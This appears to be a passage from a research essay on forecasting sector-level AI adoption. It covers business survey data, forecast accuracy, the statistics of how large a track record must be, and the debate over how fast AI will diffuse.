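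Highfill and Samuels studied the whole period for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms are learning to judge their own uses for AI, but say a longer data series is needed to confirm this. The April 2026 forecast was 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points too low, which is a reason for caution.

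The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions were, on average, within 2 percentage points of actual use. A forecast of no change would have been about as close, because national adoption under the old question rose by only about 1.2 points per half-year up to October 2024 and 2 points per half-year in the following year.

Firms did better at anticipating a change in the pace of adoption. EIG notes that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its earlier trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, at the start of 2025, which a forecast extending the earlier trend would have missed.

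In the first half of 2026, firms also did much better than a forecast of no change. They expected adoption to rise by 4.7 points and it rose by 4.0, which gives a skill of 1 − 0.7/4.0, or 0.83. The rate was still only 19.8% in the survey that closed on May 3, about two months before the forecast period ended. The firms' advantage nearly disappears when their forecasts are compared with a trend. A straight line through the log-odds of adoption in the surveys from November 2025 to April 2026 gives 22% to 23% for October, and the firms' own forecast was 23.0%.

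WeWork concludes that businesses "keep overestimating," partly because 28 of 48 states fell short of their January forecasts. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, and the states were independent, there would be about a one-in-six chance of at least 28 falling short. The largest misses, such as 17.5 points in New Mexico, are also the most likely to come from small samples.

Several features of the survey complicate such a test:

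- **The two questions differ.** A firm that uses AI in March and stops in May has done what it expected, but it doesn't count as a user in June.
- **Different firms answer.** The six panels take turns, so surveys 26 weeks apart question different panels. Surveys 24 weeks apart question the same one, unless a new yearly sample has begun. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, one sample ended on July 26, 2026, so the firms that made the April forecast were not the firms that answered in October.
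- **Some forecasts have no usable outcome.** The government shutdown stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13, 2025, and the wording changed right afterwards. Forecasts from roughly April to September 2025 therefore cannot be scored. In the last of them, 10% of firms used AI and 14% expected to, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Comparing that 14% with the 19.8% of April 2026 would make firms look far too cautious.
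- **Most firms don't answer.** The response rate was around 10% during the AI supplement, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. If AI users are more likely to respond, both expected and actual use will be too high, so the error partly cancels out in a comparison of the two.

### Expectations by sector

The BEA found that accuracy varied greatly between industries. Each sector estimate has a standard error of 1 to 3 points, so the difference between an expected and an actual rate has a standard error of about 1.4 to 4.2 points. A tester can rule out chance with 95% confidence only if the two rates differ by more than about 3 points in the best-measured sectors and 8 points in the worst.

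In November 2025, roughly 30% of finance firms used AI, and finance firms expected that share to rise by about 3 points. It was 33.9% in the survey that closed on May 3, 2026, and 36.0% in late June. Professional services firms also expected a rise of about 3 points, and their share went from 33% to 37.6% by late June. Either gap between forecast and outcome could be sampling error. TechInformed reports that Highfill and Samuels also found that firms in both sectors had underestimated their growth.

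The U.S. Census Bureau published a newer set of sector expectations in the survey that closed on May 3:

| Sector | Using AI | Expected within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | About 42% |
| Finance | 33.9% | About 39% |
| Retail | About 14% | About 17% |

The forecast period ended around the end of October 2026. By late June, the rate among information firms was 43.7%, already above the forecast, and finance had gained about two of the five percentage points expected. But Yu and colleagues give 45% for information in late March, so the sector's measured rate fell from 45% to 39.7% and then rose to 43.7% in about three months, and the same forecast can look too high or too low depending on which survey is used to check it.

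The expected rates put the three sectors in the same order as their current rates, so they predict the same order as the persistence baseline. But firms expected the gaps between sectors to change. In November 2025, firms in wholesale trade, manufacturing and education expected a gain of 5 to 6 points, about twice as much as firms in finance and professional services did.

### Did sectors move in parallel?

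The persistence baseline applies one growth rate to every sector. BTOS figures collected with a single question wording allow a first check of this assumption. The late 2025 figures come from Allen, except those for health care and all firms, which are averages of four surveys listed by Kent Applied. The late June figures come from WeWork. The last column applies the national growth rate, a k of about 0.48, to each sector, with an assumed ceiling of 100%.

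| Sector | Late 2025 | Late June 2026 | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds | Persistence forecast for half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 43.7% | 6.7 | 0.28 | January 2027 |
| Professional services | 33% | 37.6% | 4.6 | 0.20 | July 2027 |
| Finance | 30% | 36.0% | 6.0 | 0.27 | September 2027 |
| Real estate | 24% | 29.0% | 5.0 | 0.26 | May 2028 |
| Health care | 20.4% | 24.7% | 4.3 | 0.25 | October 2028 |
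| All firms | 17.5% | 21.7% | 4.2 | 0.27 | – |

The five sectors rose by similar amounts in log-odds, with differences no larger than the sampling error of roughly 0.1 for each sector. Seven months of data therefore give no sign that growth rates differ among these sectors, but the data are too noisy to rule out a difference. In percentage points, all five gained at least as much as the national average, so the remaining sectors together must have gained less than average. These include wholesale trade and manufacturing, where firms had expected the largest gains.

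In Canada, by contrast, the rest of the economy was catching up with the three leading sectors. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI in production rose from 12.2% to 19.2% in a year, or 0.54 in log-odds. The log-odds rose by only 0.28 in information (35.6% to 42.3%), 0.38 in finance (31.7% to 40.4%) and 0.08 in professional services (30.6% to 32.4%). These three sectors kept their order. A framework that predicted faster growth in lagging sectors would have forecast Canadian adoption dates more accurately than persistence.

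The persistence dates also depend on the ceiling. In the Canadian survey, 40.0% of businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them. If the same share of US health care firms thought so and never changed their minds, the ceiling would be 60%, and the forecast date for half of all US health care firms to adopt AI would move from October 2028 to about the end of 2029.

### Exposure and digital intensity

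Sector frameworks rely on characteristics that are supposed to predict adoption. The OECD compared sectors on AI talent, AI patents, exposure and adoption. Its exposure measure estimates how much AI could affect a sector's tasks, allowing for barriers such as cost and regulation. IT services, media and telecommunications rank high on all four measures, and construction ranks low.

The exceptions are mostly in manufacturing. Makers of computers and electronics have high exposure but have not widely adopted AI, possibly because it is hard to connect to their older automation systems. Makers of transport equipment are highly digital but have low exposure. The OECD article describes these patterns without giving a correlation, so it doesn't show how often exposure or digital intensity would rank two sectors correctly by adoption. The combined "AI intensity" score can't be used to test this, because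 adoption is one of its four components.

Exposure measures also depend heavily on how researchers define them. Baily and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Yin, Vu and Persico caution that such measures are "highly sensitive to the assumptions used." For example, researchers must choose whether to count only tasks that a chatbot can speed up on its own, or also tasks that need additional software. Suppose 30% of one sector's tasks qualify under the narrow definition and 45% under the broad one, while another sector has 20% and 60%. Switching from the narrow definition to the broad one would reverse the two sectors' ranking.

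### Firm size

Firm size predicts adoption well among large firms but poorly among small ones. Willison calculates that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. In the four smaller size groups, the rate was between 21% and 24%, and the smallest firms were slightly ahead of those with 5 to 19 employees.

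About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, so firm size can explain only a little of the difference between sectors when every firm counts equally. If a quarter of a sector's firms had at least 50 employees, instead of the national 5%, its adoption at these rates would be less than 2 percentage points above average. By comparison, the information sector is about 26 points ahead of retail. Manufacturers are much larger on average than real estate firms, but in late 2025 they were half as likely to use AI.

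Comparing firms of similar size gives the same result. In the data behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, very large firms in information, professional services and finance had much higher AI adoption than large firms in general. Firm size matters more in an employment-weighted test because large firms dominate the result.

Some of the figures for size groups within sectors are too noisy to use. WeWork reports that between January and July 2026, AI use rose by 10.9 points among finance firms with 100 to 249 employees and fell by 10.2 points among larger ones. Only about 440 firms with 250 or more employees, across all sectors, answer a typical BTOS survey. If 40 of them are in finance, the standard error in each survey is about 8 points, so sampling error could easily produce a 10-point fall between two surveys.

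Among the largest companies, size may be linked to AI adoption only in some industries. Yu and colleagues used a language model to score how deeply S&P 500 firms had adopted AI, based on their annual reports to the US securities regulator. In the technology sector, firms with more employees had adopted AI more deeply, but this was not the case in other sectors.

### Productivity and reported barriers

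Studies disagree on whether more productive firms are more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at productive firms in four countries. But a study of US manufacturers summarized by the Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that plants with higher labor productivity in 2019 were less likely to report using AI by 2021. The second study covers one sector before the release of ChatGPT, which may explain the difference. Still, a forecaster who had used the earlier data to set a weight for productivity would have given it the wrong sign for the later data.

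Barriers reported by firms can mislead in a similar way. In the Canadian survey, information businesses were the most likely to use AI and also the most likely to name regulatory concerns (21.9%), cost (23.6%) and a lack of skilled workers (20.9%) as limits on their use of it. Firms probably notice these barriers when they try to adopt AI, while a firm that considers AI irrelevant has no reason to mention them. A tester who scored "regulatory burden" from such answers would conclude that regulation speeds adoption. Scores based on the rules themselves, such as the number of approvals a product needs, would avoid this problem.

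### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The best-known current panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Many of its questions are about capabilities and the AI industry. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the fourth survey wave, which covered AI research, company valuations and hiring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth, which covered human-level AI and its overall impact.

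One LEAP question does concern adoption, asking what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. A future St. Louis Fed study, or a similar one chosen by an appointed panel, will supply the answer. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market version of the question, lists the experts' forecasts from before November 2025: 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. These imply a k of about 0.37 up to 2027 and 0.31 after that. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the year to November 2025, a k of 0.42. By this measure, the experts expected the share of hours to grow somewhat more slowly than the share of workers recently had. Traders in the market gave a probability of a little over 50% to a 2027 share of 10% or less.

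No accuracy scores for LEAP's adoption forecasts seem to have been published yet. The question also covers the whole economy, so even a perfect answer would not test forecasts for individual sectors. Adding sectors would be fairly easy, because outcome data already exist. For example, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, provides quarterly data on the share of information workers who use generative AI for their jobs. A panel could forecast that share for several sectors and be scored within a year.

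In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI progress and risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The questions were not about sector adoption, but the result is a reason to include skilled general forecasters in a sector panel instead of relying on industry experts alone.

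Forecasts about AI's effects are starting to accumulate too. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%, so at most one of the two employment forecasts can be close to correct.

Highfill and Samuels give an early example of how to check such forecasts. They compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew relatively fast where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount where firms had wanted to automate labor. The industry data are coarse, so some firms may have achieved their aims without a visible effect in the data. Still, firms' plans to use AI have so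 far predicted its use more reliably than their reasons for using it have predicted its effects.

### An illustrative ranking

The scores below only illustrate how the framework of Hodak and colleagues could be applied to sectors in the BTOS. Each of the framework's five categories is scored from 1 (unfavorable to adoption) to 3 (favorable). The scores are rough judgments made with the BTOS results already known.

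| Sector | Technology | Workforce | Investment | Markets | Light regulation | Total | Firms using AI, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 37% |
| Finance | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12% |
| Health care | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 20% |
| Accommodation and food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8% |

With equal weights, the totals put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. They put manufacturing and health care in the wrong order and give health care the same score as accommodation and food. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the C-index is 0.85. The technology score alone does slightly better, at 0.90, because it orders eight pairs correctly and ties the other two.

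Two small changes together make the ranking perfect. The first is to drop regulation, on the grounds that most current uses of AI, such as drafting text, don't need a regulator's approval. This ties health care with manufacturing and raises the C-index to 0.95. The second is to raise health care's market score to 3, because hospitals are short of staff and the framework treats worker shortages as a reason to automate. Both changes are easy to defend, but nobody would have looked for them if health care had come last in the survey.

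A ranking does not test the method if the judges already know the outcome, however well it fits. Even judges who have never seen BTOS data probably know that software companies use more AI than restaurants. Hodak and colleagues published in 2025, when the BTOS had been reporting AI use for well over a year.

A real test must forecast something still unknown, such as whether finance will overtake professional services in AI adoption. In late June 2026, finance was 1.6 points behind. Under the persistence baseline it stays behind, while extending each sector's trend from late 2025 puts finance ahead from about January 2027. The factors favor different sectors, because finance is more heavily regulated but probably invests more in AI. In Canada, finance was already 8 points ahead by spring 2026. A forecaster could publish weights and a probability now, then judge the result by the average of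 six BTOS surveys at the end of 2027.

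## How large a track record would have to be

One correct prediction, such as finance overtaking professional services in AI use, is weak evidence of skill. If five such predictions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being right, all five would come true by luck about 3% of the time. The number of cases a track record needs depends on the claim being tested. Eight sectors can be enough to show that a framework orders sectors better than chance, but showing that its stated probabilities are reliable may take many technologies.

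### Order

Researchers commonly rule out chance if luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the rank correlations that meet this standard. Researchers also usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The right-hand column gives rough estimates of how strong a framework's true correlation must be to meet the 5% standard 80% of the time.

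| Sectors | Correlation needed to rule out chance | True correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | – |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| 19 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

With five sectors, a framework passes only if it ranks them all in the correct order. The official US list has 19 broad sectors, excluding public administration, and with that many the pass mark is a correlation of about 0.46. A framework whose true correlation is 0.46 would pass only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured correlation as to raise it.

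One technology can provide a fair test of the order in which sectors adopt, because a delay that affects all sectors equally leaves their order unchanged. But the test is weaker if sectors adopt in groups. If the 19 sectors behave like eight groups, the correlation needed is closer to 0.74 than to the 0.46 needed if they adopt independently.

Showing that a framework beats the persistence baseline takes far more cases. Suppose the present order of sectors has a true correlation of 0.7 with the eventual order, about what electricity and computers showed over 30 years, and the framework's forecast order has a correlation of 0.8. About ten sectors are enough to show that the framework beats chance. Showing that it beats persistence takes about 170 (nine technologies with 19 sectors each) if the two forecast orders have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. If that correlation is 0.9, about 70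 sectors are enough, because chance then affects both forecasts' scores in much the same way.

Adding countries as cases would not make persistence easier to beat. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' adoption rankings are very highly correlated across technologies.

### Confidence

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval for each sector's crossing date, but only 60% of such intervals contain the actual date. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives a formula for the number of independent outcomes needed to detect this:

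N = ((z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the stated coverage of 0.8 and p is the true coverage of 0.6. z₁ is 0.84 for 80% power, and z₂ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The result is ((0.84 × 0.49 + 1.96 × 0.40) / 0.20)², or about 36.

Smaller errors take many more outcomes to detect. If an 80% interval's true coverage is 70%, the forecaster needs 137 outcomes. If it is 50%, the formula gives 17, but it relies on an approximation that fails in small samples. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests having at least five expected cases of each kind. An 80% interval should miss 20% of the time, so five expected misses require at least 25 outcomes.

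Passing the test does not prove the intervals are accurate. If 29 of 36 outcomes fall inside them, measured coverage is 81%, but true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

### Why 19 sectors are not 19 cases

The 36 outcomes must be independent, but outcomes in sectors adopting the same technology are not. A capability that arrives three years late is late for both banks and builders. A recession makes firms in most sectors postpone investment, and a national privacy law can slow adoption in all of them. The chance that 19 calibrated 80% intervals all miss is practically zero if the outcomes are independent, but 20% if one shared cause decides every result.

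The *design effect* measures how much information this correlation removes. For n sectors whose results all have the same correlation ρ with each other:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

With 19 sectors and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 10. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information, is 19/10 = 1.9 per technology, so reaching 36 takes about 19 technologies.

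| Correlation between results | Design effect | Independent cases per technology | Technologies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 30 |

Dividing the economy more finely hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand subsectors would carry less information than two independent cases.

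The correlation in this formula is between sectors' hit-or-miss results, and it is usually lower than the correlation between their errors in years. If the errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the hit-or-miss results of calibrated 80% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.16, and eight technologies would be enough. For the hit-or-miss results to have a correlation of 0.5, the errors would need a correlation of more than 0.8. That may happen when most of the uncertainty is about when a capability will arrive, since that date is the same for every sector.

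A tester can't estimate the correlation from one technology. If all the forecasts are three years early, the cause may be a shared shock or a forecaster who is always three years early. The tester can tell these apart only with forecasts for other technologies. Until then, the tester should report the result for several assumed values of the correlation.

Researchers have barely enough technologies for such a test even at the level of countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn) covers 19 technologies in 21 countries in its 2006 version and 15 in 166 countries in the published 2010 version. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 in 139 countries and finds that one common curve per technology, shifted in time and level for each country, fits the data well. If sectors behave similarly, an error in the common curve will affect the forecast for every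 sector. Comparable sector histories are much rarer, and Jovanovic and Rousseau had them only for steam, electricity and IT.

Repeating a forecast every year adds less evidence than it seems to. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of how quickly 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene, would become cheaper. By moving the starting year forward one year at a time, they obtained 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Neighboring forecasts shared most of their data and much of the period they covered, so their errors were correlated.

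Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed for correlated errors. They simulated many histories of the same lengths as the real ones, made the same forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. Someone testing sector forecasts can similarly simulate track records in which a common shock hits all sectors, then count how often a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the real one.

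Testing leads and lags (how far each sector runs ahead of or behind the average) separately from dates yields more independent cases per technology. The tester subtracts the average error across all sectors from each sector's error, which removes the error that all sectors share. If nothing else links the sectors, 19 of them provide about 18 independent cases per technology, and two technologies are enough to test 80% intervals for leads and lags. A forecaster could therefore establish a record on the gaps between sectors long before establishing one on dates.

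### How errors grow with the horizon

Muehlhauser points out that a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years. Most questions in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments had horizons of one to six months, so the results are little evidence of long-range accuracy. A tester who wants to infer long-range accuracy from short-range results needs to know how quickly errors grow as the horizon lengthens.

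They grow for two reasons. Unexpected events accumulate, and a small mistake about the trend adds up every year. Farmer and Lafond combine the two in a formula for the logarithm of a technology's cost:

mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The error is measured in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend and is the larger of the two when τ exceeds m. The factor in front accounts for estimating the size of the fluctuations.

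The growth in the actual errors matched the formula well over 20 years, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted much better. At the longest horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but few technologies had enough data to test this.

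Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so their errors would probably have been larger.

A second source of evidence is the yearly energy outlooks of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) studied in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. For electricity sales, the standard deviation of the errors was 1.5% one year ahead, 4.4% five years ahead and 8.0% ten years ahead. For several quantities, the table compares the growth of errors with the cost formula for m = 5. Price errors are in logarithms.

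| | Error at 5 years / error at 1 year | Error at 10 years / error at 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost formula, independent shocks | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Cost formula, shocks that persist | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Electricity sales | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Oil price | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Coal price | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Residential energy use | 1.1 | 1.8 |

A tenfold increase in the horizon raised the typical error by a factor of about 2 to 8. No comparable estimate seems to exist for sector adoption. If the log-odds of adoption behaved like the cost formula with independent shocks, a typical error of 0.1 after one year would become 0.5 after ten. At a growth rate k of 0.4, an error of 0.5 would shift a sector's crossing date by about 15 months. This calculation depends on the next decade's shocks resembling those of the past few years, which is doubtful for a technology that may change as much as AI.

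### Staged checks

Staged checks test a long-range forecast before its final date. The forecaster publishes the adoption level they expect in each sector after six months, two years and five years, and how large an error would refute the forecast at each stage.

The earlier BTOS comparison had a sampling error of roughly 0.1 in each sector's change in log-odds. The second column below shows how large the error in a forecast growth rate must be for a test with that sampling error to detect it 80% of the time. The third column shows how much of the variation in ten-year errors the error at each check would predict, and is derived from the cost formula with independent shocks and m = 5.

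| Check after | Detectable error in a sector's k | Variation in ten-year errors it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.56 | 14% |
| 2 years | 0.14 | 43% |
| 5 years | 0.06 | 75% |

National growth in AI use since late 2025 corresponds to a k of about 0.48. If a sector grew at that rate, the first check, at six months, would still fail about a third of the time to refute a forecast that the sector's adoption would stop entirely. National figures are more precise, so this check is mainly useful for refuting forecasts of the overall pace.

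A two-year check can distinguish a growth rate of 0.3 from one of 0.5 in a single sector. It can also determine the order of sectors that are close together now but growing at different rates.

**Over five years**, ceilings start to matter. The two curves from the section on early data, with ceilings of 100% and 50%, were almost identical up to about 20% adoption. Five years after that point, they have reached 66% and 44%, a difference the check can easily detect. A sector that starts at 5% would reach 28% on one curve and 26% on the other in five years, and the check might well miss that difference.

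These detection limits allow only for sampling error. Real shocks also change the course of adoption, so a sound forecast can miss an early check by more than the survey's margin of error. The refutation limits should also allow for such shocks.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of rejecting a sound forecast by accident. With three checks at the 5% level, the overall risk can reach 15%. Testing each at 1.7% keeps it to about 5%.

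A forecast that is accurate at first may not stay accurate, and an early error may even be in the opposite direction from later ones. The 2010 expert panel on physicians' electronic records forecast 36.0% adoption for 2012, below the actual 39.6%, but its forecast for 2015 was almost 6 points too high. An early check can refute what a forecast implies about the next few years, but it can't confirm the forecast for later years.

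### Intervals based on past errors

The width of an *empirical prediction interval* is based on the forecaster's past errors at the same horizon. To put a range around a two-year forecast, the forecaster calculates the standard deviation of the errors in earlier two-year forecasts. If it is 0.3 in log-odds and the new forecast is 40% adoption, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, from 31% to 49%.

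Kaack and colleagues tested this approach on 18 quantities in the EIA's outlooks, including fuel prices, production and energy use. They started with errors from outlooks up to 2002, built intervals around the forecasts in later ones, and scored the results with the CRPS. They compared four methods:

- the past errors exactly as they occurred
- the same errors shifted so that their median was zero
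- a bell curve with the standard deviation of the past errors, centered on the forecast
- a bell curve with a width based on how much the quantity itself had varied

The bell curve based on past errors did best for 9 of the 18 quantities, and it was significantly better than the EIA's high and low scenarios for nearly all of them. The range between those scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values. A reader who treated the scenarios as probability ranges, which the EIA does not intend, would have been far too confident.

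Past errors were a better guide to the width of the range than to its center. When Kaack and colleagues corrected the EIA's forecasts for their past bias, the forecasts got worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. A sector forecaster who was two years too early last time should therefore be cautious about adding two years to the next forecast. Persistence also beat the EIA's main forecast for 10 of the 18, partly because several long-running trends had recently flattened.

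There is little evidence for long horizons. The EIA's record contains only about 30 yearly outlooks, and the test included five outcomes at nine years ahead and two at twelve. Errors in successive outlooks were often similar, so even these numbers overstate how much independent evidence there is.

Empirical intervals can also be too narrow. In *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, two versions of the method, both meant to cover 95% of outcomes, covered 91% and 86% of the annual figures for 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. A conventional statistical model covered 93%, but the better empirical version had the best interval score, which also favors narrow ranges.

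Sector forecasters have few past errors to learn from. They can get more by backtesting on earlier technologies, but they should count technologies, not sectors, when judging how reliable the resulting forecast intervals' width is. The estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 35% with errors from five independent technologies, and by about 17% with errors from 19. Forecasters can also benefit from estimating the error shared across sectors separately from the sector-specific error, because they have many more cases for estimating the sector-specific error.

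The forecaster needs errors from ten-year forecasts to set a ten-year interval. The forecaster could scale up two-year errors instead, but the right multiplier can vary widely, as the energy data show.

### What each amount of evidence permits

The calibration rows assume 19 sectors per technology, with a correlation of 0.5 between sectors in whether their forecasts hit or miss. The rows on leads and lags and on persistence assume that no further links between cases reduce the amount of evidence.

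| Evidence | Claim it permits if the result is good |
|---|---|
| One correct pair of sectors | None about skill |
| 5 sectors, one technology | The order beats chance, but only if it is perfect |
| 8 sectors, one technology | The order beats chance, if the correlation is at least 0.74 |
| 19 sectors, one technology | The order beats chance, if the correlation is at least 0.46 |
| Six-month check | The forecast of the overall pace is not badly wrong so far |
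| Two-year check | A sector's growth rate so far is probably within about 0.14 of the forecast |
| Five-year check | The ceiling is plausible for sectors that started at about 20% |
| 2 technologies | 80% intervals for leads and lags probably cover more than 60% |
| 9 technologies | The order beats persistence, if the true correlations are about 0.8 and 0.7 |
| 19 technologies | 80% intervals for dates probably cover more than 60% |
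| 73 technologies | 80% intervals for dates probably cover more than 70% |

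## Whether a past record carries over to transformative AI

A good record on earlier technologies supports a forecast about AI only if the factors behind the forecast still affect adoption as they did before. Suppose a framework ranked sectors well for electricity, computers and cloud computing. People had to install all three, so sectors with skilled staff and modern equipment had an advantage. If AI can do much of the installation itself, that advantage shrinks, and the framework's weights on staff and equipment will be too high even if they passed every backtest.

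A moderate change in weights can reverse a forecast ranking. In the earlier example, finance ranks above construction only if digital maturity has more than about 45% of the weight, so construction would move ahead if AI lowered that weight from 60% to 40%. Backtesting on more past technologies would not reveal this change if the 60% weight was right for all of them.

### The case for slow adoption

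Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that they expect this even if AI capabilities keep improving quickly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank presentation, Narayanan divides the process into four stages with different limits. Researchers who invent methods tend to concentrate on the same ideas. Companies that turn a method into a product have to make it reliable as well as capable. Users need time to learn the product and find out whether it is safe. Finally, organizations, laws and norms have to adapt.

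Later stages also slow earlier ones, because developers learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have taken about 20 years, partly because developers must test each version on real roads. Medicine has similar limits. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

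The newest evidence for this view comes from software engineering, which has few regulatory barriers and has adopted AI unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They argue that AI has sped up the middle step while people still limit the other two, and that most other professions are even better protected. However, the study's release count doesn't measure how much each release contains, so the real gain may be larger than 30%.

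### The case that AI removes the old obstacles

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI with a new employee. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) calls slow diffusion an excuse for AI's missing capabilities. In a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he points out that an AI can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its copies. A company that has vetted one copy can use as many as it needs. Companies hire people all the time, even though people are harder to recruit and train than AI. If Patel is right, slow adoption so far mainly reflects weak systems and is poor evidence of how quickly companies will adopt better ones.

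*The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* (Robusto, 2025) uses *plasticity* to mean how easily people can adapt a technology to new tasks after its introduction. Steam engines needed complementary inventions for each new use, while developers can retrain an AI model for new uses. AI may therefore lower the cost of co-invention, which Agrawal and colleagues consider a main reason why some organizations adopt technologies early.

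The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid AI progress, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this use has mostly bypassed institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter cites a survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Part of the dispute about speed is therefore about which adoption measure to use.

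New firms could also speed up adoption. Ojha reports in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects startups to help hesitant companies use AI, and to replace them if that fails. A bank's old IT systems would then do little to slow adoption across banking, because customers could move to a new bank without them.

Amodei expects adoption to take time. He told Patel that large companies adopt Anthropic's coding agent faster than they usually adopt new technology, but many months after startups do, because they must first complete legal, security and compliance checks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI may be more capable than everyone in one to two years, but would take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. His company sells these systems, so he has unusually good data on their adoption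 but a financial interest in expecting more of it.

One episode gives some support to both sides. Almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence that access to a capability is not the same as adoption. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so that users' habits no longer limited adoption.

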